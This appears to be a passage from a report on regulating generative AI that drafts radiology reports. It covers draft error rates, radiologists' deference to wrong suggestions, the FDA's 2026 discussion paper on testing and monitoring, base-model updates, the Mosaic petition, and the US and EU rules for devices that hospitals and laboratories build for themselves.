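*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), a study of the chest X-ray model MAIRA-X, is the best comparison of unedited drafts with radiologists' reports. Three radiologists rated each report and found no critical error in 95.4 per cent of the AI reports and 97.0 per cent of the originals. Wrong sentences appeared in 12.3 per cent of the AI reports and 11.0 per cent of the originals. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted AI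 and human reports at similar rates, and the rates of missed findings were also similar, at 18.5 per cent for the AI and 17.8 per cent for the radiologists.

By the MAIRA-X figures, 46 of every 1,000 drafts contain a critical error, compared with 30 of every 1,000 reports written from scratch. Radiologists who edited the drafts would have to catch just over a third of the critical errors in them, and add none, to do as well as writing from scratch. If they caught more, patients would be better off with the drafts, so the value of drafting depends heavily on how carefully radiologists check them.

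### Deference to the draft

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. In 12 cases, the researchers deliberately had the AI suggest a wrong rating. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

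If radiologists checked drafts the same way, the inexperienced ones would fall short of the one-third mark and the very experienced ones would exceed it. The comparison is rough, because rating a mammogram is a different job from editing a report and the researchers included the wrong suggestions deliberately. In a related experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice lowered accuracy by similar amounts whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert, so radiologists who sign off trainees' drafts may already face some of this problem.

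Other results suggest that radiologists don't simply accept the AI's output. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), an eye-tracking study with 35 chest X-rays, the AI model alone did better than the readers it assisted, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was right. The Singapore radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7 per cent of cases but added a finding that the AI had not flagged in only 3.1 per cent. Lunit's software may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have stopped looking once they had dealt with its suggestions. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody independently established what each X-ray showed.

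The FDA's guidance separates errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. Radiologists can question a false finding because it appears in the draft, but nothing in the draft alerts them to a missing one, and the draft may describe the area as normal. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that she worries about radiologists diluting their expertise by accepting mediocre reports.

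A maker could test for this with Dratsch's method by deleting a real finding from some drafts, replacing it with a normal statement, and counting how often radiologists put the finding back. The test should start with the 12-second readings of normal X-rays, because the software saves the most time there and an omission would be easiest to miss.

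## The FDA's proposals for testing and updating generative devices

Companies developing report-drafting software still have no published standard for the evidence they will need. On 18 August 2026 the FDA set out some ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Makers normally test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The paper starts from the problem, obvious with drafted reports, that a generative device may have too many of both "for such testing to be practical", as agency staff wrote in a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

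The paper grew out of the agency's advisory committee meeting on generative AI in November 2024. The FDA says the paper sets no expectations for future submissions and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

### The risk grid

The FDA would rank each function of a product by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence has four levels: the function gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. Harm ranges from limited to severe, and risk rises with both independence and harm.

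Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only informs. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that autonomously starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

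The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so a maker could not lower the ranking by adding "talk to your doctor". Functions for patients may rank higher than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a measurement can also carry significant risk if the user can't tell whether it is right, even though it doesn't direct anyone to act.

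The examples come mostly from general medicine, so placing radiology software on the grid takes some interpretation.

| Product | Independence | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Triage flag for a collapsed lung | Directs the radiologist to open one X-ray sooner | Usually limited, because a missed case keeps its place in the queue |
| Drafted chest X-ray report, reviewed by a radiologist | Gives information, and directs action where it recommends a follow-up scan | Severe if the radiologist accepts a wrong "no pneumothorax" |
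| Normal report that goes out without review | Acts alone | Severe, because no radiologist sees the X-ray |

The reviewed draft and the unreviewed report could contain the same words from the same model, differing only in whether a radiologist looks at the X-ray. The American College of Radiology said in *ACR Testimony to FDA DHAC on GenAI Oversight* that review by a radiologist who can correct the text partly mitigates the risk of a drafted report. The college and the Radiological Society of North America had earlier told the FDA that software reading images without a radiologist was not yet safe, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI*.

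The grid counts supervision in a device's favor without measuring how good the supervision is. If readers in the Singapore study mostly just approved the software's text during their 12-second readings of normal X-rays, the product was closer to the unreviewed report than its label suggests.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. When software acts more independently, fewer people can catch its errors, so harm becomes more likely. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong, which a maker can find out only by testing.

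Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid also doesn't settle whether a function is a device, how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions relate to classes I, II and III.

### UpDoc and the claim that no generative device exists

One of the FDA's high-ranking examples, advice on adjusting insulin, resembles UpDoc's type 2 diabetes app, which the agency has already cleared. Sources disagree on whether the app counts as generative. UpDoc describes it as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, but in September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI and none enabled by generative AI. According to the law firm McGuireWoods,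 UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, six months after the FDA's clearance letter of 23 December 2025.

Patients talk to the app by voice or text, and it gives them insulin instructions. According to *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA's decision summary for the device, K253281, describes separate conversation and clinical services. The patient's doctor sets the dosing rules, glucose targets and safety limits. For example, a rule might be to add two units of insulin if morning glucose stays above 130 for three days. The language model would turn "one-forty when I woke up" into 140, a fixed algorithm would apply the rule, and the model would tell the patient the result.

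The FDA cleared the app in the product category for drug dose calculators, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The regulation for that category describes a calculator for predicting normal lung function, so an old category can evidently cover very different software when the software's medical output is a calculation.

The spokesperson's statement is too broad. The FDA's 2024 paper for its advisers used the term "GenAI-enabled device" for devices to which generative AI is integral, and patients use UpDoc's app by talking to it. The evidence that a language model handles the conversation comes mainly from the company's announcement and one of its patents, but nothing in the FDA's record contradicts it. The FDA has therefore cleared a device that uses generative AI, but it has not yet authorised one whose medical findings or advice come from a generative model,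 which is probably what the spokesperson meant.

Report-drafting software can't easily copy UpDoc's design, because the text the model writes is itself the medical output. The nearest equivalent would be a tool that only puts a radiologist's confirmed findings into sentences.

### Licensing software like a doctor

For devices that generate medical content, the FDA suggests testing competence. Medical schools and licensing boards use exams, supervised practice and later re-evaluation rather than testing students on every case they may meet. The agency reasons that a device with open-ended inputs could be assessed similarly.

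The idea comes from researchers who proposed regulating clinical AI more like clinicians. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA (2026), as well as articles by Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum (2026) and Freyer and colleagues in Nature Medicine (2025). Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues.

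The FDA's proposal is narrower than a medical licence, which covers a doctor's whole field. The agency would evaluate the finished device for its intended use and "not the foundation model standing alone", so it would not authorise a product just because its base model scored well on an exam. This is sensible, because the instructions, safeguards, interface and workflow that a company adds can all change how well the model performs.

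The best argument for competence testing is that a maker can't collect enough positive cases to test every finding on Dreyer's list. It can instead test a sample of those findings together with general skills, such as admitting uncertainty. If several companies used the same exam, reviewers could also compare their scores, which they can't do when each company assembles its own test set.

The main argument against it is that exams work for people partly because human skills are correlated. A radiologist who correctly diagnoses 50 difficult cases can almost certainly tell whether an image is missing, but models with good scores have failed to do so. An exam for software therefore has to test for abilities that examiners take for granted in people.

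A licensing board can suspend one doctor, whose mistakes affect only that doctor's patients, but a flaw in a widely used model can simultaneously affect every hospital that uses it. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) notes that it is unclear how comparing software with an average clinician would fit with legal liability for harm.

### Ten elements of benchmarking

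The exam stage is "device benchmarking", or testing the finished product at scale outside clinical care. The FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would use those that suit its product's purpose and risk. The last column applies each element to drafted chest X-ray reports.

| Element | What the FDA would test | Example for a drafted report |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising and escalating danger | Raising the alarm in time, without raising it too often | Puts a collapsed lung first in the impression |
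| Staying in scope | Resisting manipulation, without refusing proper requests | Declines to suggest a drug dose |
| Calibration and deferral | Avoiding false confidence | Calls a faint shadow uncertain |
| Clinical knowledge and fidelity to the task | Following current guidelines | Recommends the right follow-up for a nodule |
| Gathering and analysing information | Considering enough possibilities before concluding | Still reports the nodule after finding a broken rib |
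| Quantities and measurements | Correct units, no implausible values | Rejects a nodule diameter of 70 centimetres |
| Communication | Clear wording that doesn't encourage blind trust | Marks sentences that nobody has confirmed |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Stable results across repeated runs and rewording | Reports the same findings ten times out of ten |
| Performance in subgroups | Similar results across groups of people | Works as well for women as for men |
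| Agentic skills, for software that takes actions | Noticing tool errors, asking a human before irreversible steps | Asks before sending a report to the ward |

Many of the tests that Innolitics lists under these headings suit a patient chatbot better than an imaging tool. They cover emotional manipulation, dialects and long conversations. None of them checks whether the model used the image. A maker of drafting software could check this cheaply with Lotfinia's image-swapping test.

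Device makers would set their test methods and pass marks in advance, and experts independent of both the maker and the model's developer would grade the answers. The FDA warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients. An outside body could prevent such leaks by keeping the test cases secret, and the agency asks whether qualified third parties could do this.

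The FDA would also accept a language model as the grader if it met the same standard of independence. Innolitics, whose founder has argued for this since 2024, suggests having people grade 1,000 reports to train such a model before it grades the rest of a set of 10,000. This would save a great deal of radiologists' time, but the grader's own errors affect the result. Suppose 5 per cent of drafts contain a serious error, and the grader catches 90 per cent of those but also wrongly fails 3 per cent of good drafts. Of 1,000 drafts, it would fail 45 bad ones and about 29 good ones, so the maker would measure an error rate of 7.4 per cent. With a sample that people have also graded, the maker can estimate the grader's two error rates and correct for them:

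$$\text{true rate} = \frac{0.074 - 0.03}{0.90 - 0.03} \approx 0.05$$

The correction fails if the grader performs differently on the other drafts, for example because they contain rarer diseases. A grader built on the same base model as the device might also miss the same errors.

### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

A device that passes its benchmarks may still do badly in a hospital, so the FDA would add a second stage. It lists five approaches, from the least to the most demanding:

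1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on stored data from real patients. Synthetic cases can fill gaps.
2. In shadow deployment, the device runs on live cases but clinicians don't see its output.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, with or without knowing its source.
5. A prospective study follows the device in use, sometimes with randomisation.

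The FDA says that a prospective study may not be necessary in every case. Actors are of little use for testing software that reads X-rays, but the other four approaches are suitable. Lim's comparison in Seoul combined retrospective evaluation with clinician adjudication, and the Northwestern study was prospective but not randomised. Shadow deployment would suit drafting tools particularly well, because the radiologist's own report, written without seeing the draft, provides a comparison for each case. But shadow deployment can't measure whether drafts make radiologists careless, which requires a study in which radiologists use them.

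The maker also needs a standard to compare the device with. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", and it asks whether generalists or specialists should be the comparison. It also notes that, for some products, the clinician and the device should be tested together. For drafting software, whether to test this way could decide the outcome. In the MAIRA-X study, the software alone performed slightly worse than radiologists, but radiologists who edited its drafts might do better than either.

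Sample size is another open question. Suppose a maker wants to show that its drafts have critical errors at most one percentage point more often than radiologists' reports, and that the true rate for both is 3 per cent. The standard formula gives the number of reports needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97}{0.01^2} \approx 4{,}560$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 2.5 per cent risk of passing a product that is worse by the full margin and an 80 per cent chance of passing one that is as good. If three radiologists graded each report, as in Lim's study, they would do more than 27,000 gradings in total. With a margin of two points, the maker would need only about 1,140 reports per group, but a product with errors in nearly 5 per cent of its drafts could then pass.

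### Less certainty before sale, more checking after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after sale. Makers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model, and watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy when patients, scanners or the underlying model change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs.

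Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. The firm argues that a study before launch tests one version on one set of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that paying for evidence before sale can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. The firm's clients would benefit from cheaper market entry, but the argument about unpredicted failures is sound.

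The trade also means that some patients encounter errors that a larger study would have found first. How many depends on how quickly monitoring detects a problem. Suppose reviewers check 100 of a product's drafts each month, the normal rate of serious errors is 3 per cent, and seven or more errors trigger an investigation. Chance alone would trigger one in about 3 per cent of months. If an update then doubled the error rate to 6 per cent, each monthly review would have only a 39 per cent chance of triggering an investigation, and the chance of three months passing without one would be 22 per cent. At 10,000 drafts a month, radiologists would have about 900 additional serious errors to catch over those three months. If reviewers checked 400 drafts a month and investigated at 19 or more errors, they would catch the change in the first month nearly nine times out of ten.

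Monitoring is also easier for some products than for others, which makes the trade most attractive for the products that need it least. Radiologists read every X-ray after a triage flag, so their readings provide the right answers at no extra cost. For a reviewed draft, the maker can count what radiologists delete, but not the findings that both the draft and the radiologist missed. For an unreviewed normal report, the hospital would have to pay someone to read a sample again.

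The agency has been cautious about such trades before, and refused the one proposed in Harrison.ai's petition. Lenz notes that FDA guidance on benefit and risk already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps in evidence, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. The agency is more open to the idea in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, one participant offers therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

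### When a supplier changes the base model

A device's accuracy can also change when another company updates the model it is built on. For example, three companies might use one supplier's base model to build a triage alert, a tool that outlines lung nodules and a tool that drafts reports, and the supplier might then release a new version that is better on average.

The triage company fitted its head to the old encoder. The new encoder gives different numbers for the same X-ray, so the head's old weights no longer make sense and the company has to refit and retest the head. The nodule company has to do the same, and may find that the new version is worse at small nodules although the triage company's results improved. If the drafting company uses the model over the internet, its software may keep running but write different reports, even though nobody at the company changed the prompt or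 anything else.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can cover some of this. Under the FDA's clearance letter for UpDoc, which has such a plan, the maker needs no new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with the authorised plan, but does need one for a major change in intended use. The triage company's plan might let it move to a new encoder only if the refitted head keeps a sensitivity and specificity of at least 95 per cent on a locked set of test scans. The company doesn't have to know in advance what the supplier will change, because the test is the same for any change.

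This works less well for drafted reports, because the plan would need tests for every kind of finding the model can write about, and the maker would have to repeat them at each update. The FDA asks what should happen if a maker can't fully specify future changes, and which changes a maker could handle within its own quality system. Lenz adds that the quality rules require new verification when a maker changes the design. Because a generative device may drift without any distinct change, Lenz says, the rules may need updating.

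The simplest protection is version pinning, in which the device maker keeps using one version of the base model until it has tested the next. Aidoc, which owns its base model, can lock it. A company that downloads an open-weight model such as MedGemma can keep its copy indefinitely. One that rents access depends on its contract, and the supplier may eventually retire the old version. Pinning also preserves a model's faults, so a company that discovers one has to decide whether to keep selling the flawed device or switch versions before it has finished testing.

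Contracts can also require the supplier to give notice of changes. Innolitics' founder proposed in 2024 that device makers check on the supplier by rerunning a standard test every night. For a triage alert, an unchanged model should give identical scores on identical scans, so a single different score is a warning. Generated text often varies between runs even when the model hasn't changed, so the drafting company would have to compare error rates over many reports, which takes longer.

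The FDA has suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, through which the base model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to, with permission, in their submissions. The FDA's list of possible contents includes the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care, results for subgroups, and commitments to announce updates. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the file to those for drug capsules. A capsule manufacturer may want to keep its recipe from the drug company, but the FDA needs to know it to review the drug.

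Master files would address a gap, because device makers can't submit information they don't have. They would also show the FDA which products share a base model, since their submissions would cite the same file. But the agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A supplier that earns only a small part of its revenue from medical customers might not file one. Innolitics thinks some suppliers would file to attract device makers as customers, which seems plausible for companies such as HOPPR that specialise in medical imaging.

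### Responses to the paper

The FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a summary of the responses.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs, but it doesn't want the grid to become a new classification system alongside the legal one. It argues that the line between giving information and directing action is unclear, so two makers could place similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around them. This concern is reasonable because companies already choose narrow claims to fit existing device types. For example, a company could remove follow-up recommendations from a drafting tool to move it one step to the left on the grid, while keeping the findings that cause most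 of the risk.

The Chamber also rejects the word "competency" because it implies general, human-like ability, and asks for tests of specific clinical tasks instead. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the FDA would choose benchmarks according to each device's intended use, and most of the ten elements could be written as tasks. It matters more if the agency adopts a common exam, which the Chamber wants industry and standards bodies to help design.

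Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. The argument is strong for faults in a base model, which no hospital could find by reading reports one at a time. It is weaker for errors that a radiologist could see in the image, because the case for calling a drafted report lower-risk depends on the radiologist checking it. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

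Some stakeholders who spoke to MedTech Dive wanted the FDA to go further. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the emphasis on monitoring and said that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic illness, wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health, which would depart from device law's reliance on makers' claims.

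Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit within existing processes, but that controls after sale, such as monitoring, may need new legal authority. This weakens the proposed trade, because the FDA would be giving up evidence it can clearly demand now in exchange for monitoring it might not be able to enforce later. Companies and radiologists had already disagreed about the wider framework after the 2024 meeting. AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, thought the agency's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

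The FDA has not yet turned these proposals into policy. The department's spokesperson said that the paper would inform future guidance, and Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the agency still planned to develop a policy. Covington expects this to take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. It authorised its first change control plans as early as 2020, well before Congress wrote them into law. If the FDA follows the same course with generative devices, the first report-drafting tool it authorises will probably set the standard of evidence before any guidance does.

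## Models adapted by hospitals and laboratories

The FDA's ideas for generative devices assume that a company finishes the product, tests it and takes responsibility for it. But a hospital can also buy or download a base model, fine-tune it on its own reports, write a fixed prompt and connect the result to its radiologists' workstations. The supplier can then argue that it sold a model, not a device, and the hospital can argue that it sold nothing. If the FDA accepts both arguments, nobody has to show the agency that the tool works before radiologists use it on patients.

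### The Mosaic petition

On 12 August 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, the part of Radiology Partners that owns Cognita, filed a citizen petition asking the FDA to address this gap. The petition, which the agency has to answer, covers VLMs that companies sell for reading medical images. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*, Mosaic argues that a VLM designed, trained and marketed for this purpose meets the legal definition of a device even if the buyer fine-tunes it before use. Mosaic also wants the FDA to explain when such a model is a finished device rather than a component, and what the developer, the distributor and the hospital each have to do.

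The American statute counts components as devices, but the FDA generally expects the maker of the finished product to register, run a quality system and seek clearance. A supplier could therefore accept that its model is legally a device and still avoid review by calling it a component rather than a finished product.

Mosaic also argues that the practice of medicine doesn't protect the seller. Federal law stops the FDA from interfering when a doctor uses a legally marketed device on a patient for a purpose outside its label. This protection covers only doctors and only legally marketed devices, so a company that sells an unreviewed model has little claim to it. Hospitals have more protection than suppliers. Under the FDA's 2022 software policy, a licensed practitioner who makes or alters software solely for use in their own practice, including by colleagues in a group practice, is not a manufacturer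 unless they promote it to others.

Mike Peresie, Mosaic's president, wrote in the petition that some developers disclaim responsibility for a model's reliability or legal compliance in their contracts, which leaves radiologists with "substantial responsibility" for deciding whether it suits the job. RT Medical, an imaging software vendor that quotes the petition, says that if the FDA agrees with Mosaic, many of the models hospitals can now buy are out of compliance, and that if it disagrees, a company can avoid review by leaving the last round of training to the customer.

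Mosaic has a commercial interest in the answer. It bought Cognita in November 2025, and Radiology Partners (2025) announced that Cognita's models power Mosaic Drafting, a tool for X-rays and head CTs that carries the caution "Investigational device". Mosaic is paying for trials to get FDA authorisation, a cost that a rival avoids by selling a similar model as a component. The petition also concerns only models that companies distribute commercially. Radiology Partners has a network of more than 4,000 radiologists, so it could gain a great deal from a model it never sold. These interests help explain which models the petition covers, but they don't make its legal argument wrong.

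The FDA normally has 180 days to respond to a citizen petition, so a response would be due in early February 2027, but it can send a tentative reply and keep studying the question. If the FDA doesn't respond, the petition is not automatically granted, whereas Harrison.ai's exemption request would have been.

### The case for calling the model a component

The component argument fits some products better than others. HOPPR's chest X-ray model, released in July 2025, lets customers train yes-or-no classifiers with their own labelled images. HOPPR also gives them training records to use in their regulatory submissions (Imaging Technology News, *HOPPR Releases New Chest Radiography Model*, 2025). Sham Sokka of DeepHealth, the first commercial customer, called the model a "development tool". Until a customer adds labels and a cut-off, it gives a clinician nothing to act on. A customer such as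 DeepHealth also expects to take the finished product to the FDA, and that submission would still need evidence.

HOPPR's chest CT model is closer to what Mosaic has in mind. It writes text about the lungs, heart, bones and upper abdomen, and HOPPR offers it to "development teams" with help adapting it. Imaging Technology News' *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR* (2026) describes the output as "image characteristics" rather than "findings". But HOPPR also advertises that it made sure aortic injuries, pulmonary embolisms and collapsed lungs were well represented in the training data. Under the American test of objective intent, the FDA could consider that statement and the model's design along with the label. HOPPR's platform also carries models from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Stanford, so the duties of distributors matter too.

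Suppliers rely on written terms to limit how hospitals use open models. In its model card for MedGemma, Google tells developers to validate and adapt the model for their own use, and says its outputs are not intended to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. Google can't see what a hospital does with a downloaded copy. Much as with a research-use label, the supplier disclaims clinical use, and a hospital that goes ahead takes on the responsibility.

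Test results support the advice to adapt these models before use. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six vision-language models (VLMs), run without adaptation on 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which showed a nodule. The best, LLaVA-Rad, found 27 per cent of the nodules, or about 42. CheXpert Plus found one. The study used a single dataset and didn't include dedicated detection software for comparison, but results this poor suggest that an unadapted model is not a working diagnostic tool. A hospital that skipped adaptation could get similarly poor results, and nobody outside the hospital would have to check.

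Treating every such model as a finished device would cause problems. A university that posts an image encoder for free could not pay for a submission and would struggle to specify the model's intended use. FDA authorisation of the base model would also not cover a hospital's fine-tuned version, because its weights are different. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include foundation model providers, asked the FDA not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition. This doesn't resolve the disagreement, which is about which tools meet that definition.

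One workable test would be whether a clinician could act on the output of the model as delivered. An encoder that returns 1,280 numbers would be a component, and a model that writes "small left pneumothorax" would be a device, whatever the customer does to it later. The FDA has not proposed this test. Sellers could try to evade it by leaving out a small final piece, but it would still catch the models that Mosaic is most worried about.

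### Health systems that build their own

A large health system may be able to build its own model instead of buying one. Northwestern Medicine used its own clinical data to build the drafting tool that Huang and colleagues studied, and ran it across 11 hospitals in 2024, according to Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025). Palmer later reported that the FDA had authorised no drafting tools, which implies that this one was not authorised either. Mozziyar Etemadi, a co-author, said that custom models are "well within reach of a typical health system". This is probably optimistic, since few health systems have Northwestern's engineers or its archive.

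Northwestern has two patents on the technology and has begun to commercialise it, according to Applied Radiology's *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy*. The FDA's allowance for practitioners' own software would not extend to sales to other hospitals. Selling the model would therefore clearly require evidence for the FDA, though it is unclear whether using the same model in-house would.

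Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argued in JAMA Health Forum that Congress should create separate rules for the AI that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate it as a commercial device or leave it unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Liability is also unsettled. A draft federal bill from March 2026 would let courts treat a hospital that "substantially modifies" an AI system as its developer, and hold the hospital and the supplier jointly liable if both contributed to the harm (Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*). Provider groups want developers to carry the responsibility, as Vaidya reported, but that is harder to justify when the hospital did part of the development.

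### Laboratory-developed tests

Pathology departments have made their own tests for decades. A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, validates and runs, instead of buying an authorised kit. Many of the antibody stains that pathologists use to work out where a tumour came from are laboratory-developed tests. American laboratories run these tests under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which set laboratory quality standards. For most of those decades, the FDA chose not to enforce device rules against the tests.

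The FDA adopted a rule in 2024 to end this policy for most such tests. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (Calderaro, Morement and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule spared traditional stains but would have restricted AI tools for reading slides. The agency argued that laboratories now run more tests, use them for riskier decisions such as choosing a cancer drug, and rely on complex proprietary algorithms. A laboratory trade association and a society of molecular pathologists sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. The judge held that a laboratory's test is a professional service, not a device, so the FDA's authority over devices does not cover it. The FDA did not appeal, and withdrew the rule that September.

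The ruling helps laboratories that build slide-reading models, but the case was not about such software. The FDA regards programs that analyse digital slides as devices, and it could argue that a model is a product used in the test, like a scanner, rather than part of the service. A laboratory can best counter this argument if it trained the model itself and its own pathologists sign every report. Its position is weaker if it downloaded an open model and used it unchanged. Calderaro and colleagues advise laboratories to retrain an open model, validate it on local tissue and stains, and monitor it, so that they become its true "manufacturer". Their advice and Mosaic both concern, from opposite sides, how much work by the user makes a model the user's own.

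Radiology departments can't use this route, because CLIA covers tests on material taken from the body. Two departments in one hospital could therefore adapt the same kind of base model and be in different legal positions because one reads biopsies and the other reads X-rays.

Supporters of home-built AI say that laboratories already know how to control imperfect tests. CDX2, a stain that points to bowel cancer, is negative in up to 5 per cent of bowel cancers and positive in some other tumours, so pathologists combine it with other evidence. They also run control tissue with a known result alongside the patient's sample. *Advancing homebrew AI in diagnostic practice*, a reply to Calderaro's team, recommends similar positive and negative controls for AI models, along with calibration, maintenance logs and regular inspection by the laboratory director. It also warns of a shortage of qualified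 staff.

Controls like these would show that a new scanner had upset the model. They would be less useful for rare tumours, which are the best reason for building a model locally, because companies have little incentive to serve such small markets. Suppose a laboratory has 12 stored cases of a rare cancer and its model detects all 12. The lower 95 per cent limit on the sensitivity is

$$0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

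so the model could still be missing more than one case in five. Calderaro and colleagues suggest that pathology societies collect and share test sets, which is probably the only practical way to get enough cases.

### The European exemption

The EU has written an exemption for home-made devices into Article 5(5) of both the MDR and the IVDR. It frees a hospital or laboratory from most of the regulation, including assessment by a notified body, the independent organisation that checks most medical software before sale. MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), non-binding advice from a group of member-state representatives, explains the conditions. The institution has to:

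- make and use the device only within its own legal entity, and not on an industrial scale;
- meet the regulation's relevant safety and performance requirements;
- work under a suitable quality management system, which for laboratories means the ISO 15189 standard or national equivalents;
- justify that no equivalent device with a CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules) would serve its patients well enough;
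- publish a declaration that identifies the device, and give details to the authorities on request;
- review how the device performs in use and correct any problems.

The guidance is clearer than American law on fine-tuning. Making a device includes building it from parts of other products, or modifying an existing device to create a new one. A hospital that fine-tunes MedGemma to read its own patients' X-rays would therefore be the maker of an in-house device. So would an institution that gives a research-use product a medical purpose. Several hospitals can share one tool if they belong to one legal entity, and staff can use software remotely, but patients can't use it at home.

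Under the guidance, the ban on transfers does not cover patient specimens or written procedures, because neither is a device. Two laboratories that both use Virchow2 could therefore exchange slides and a procedure for training a tumour-detecting head. If one sent the other the head's 1,281 trained parameters, it would probably have transferred a device, even though the second laboratory could get almost the same parameters by following the procedure.

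The condition about equivalent products is the hardest to meet for common tasks. Broad commercial chest X-ray software is already on sale in Europe, so a hospital would have to show why its own tool is better for its patients. Legislators have postponed the same condition in the IVDR. MLL, a large leukaemia laboratory in Munich, has used the exemption for a series of AI tests. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a Spanish project that built its own eye-screening software. It recommends developing software in-house only for institutions with the resources, and calls the regulatory work unavoidable.

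In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these conditions. LabMed, a British association for laboratory medicine, set out the proposed IVDR changes alongside the current text. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) assesses the effects on AI.

| Condition | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Not allowed to another legal entity | Allowed to another health institution for reasons of public health, patient safety or patient health |
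| Equivalent product on the market | The institution must justify not using it | MDR: ten more years of use after one appears. IVDR: no such condition |
| Public declaration | Required | Kept by the Commission, but a draft report in the European Parliament would remove it |

BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, supports easier transfers because software from one institution can help patients in others. Freyer and colleagues expect the change to make in-house development more worthwhile, but think the new conditions would be weak. Almost any transfer would qualify because every medical device is supposed to serve patient health, and a developer can add a feature to make its software differ from any commercial equivalent. They also warn that a company could reach patients without any assessment of its own by supplying software that a hospital puts into service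 under the hospital's quality system.

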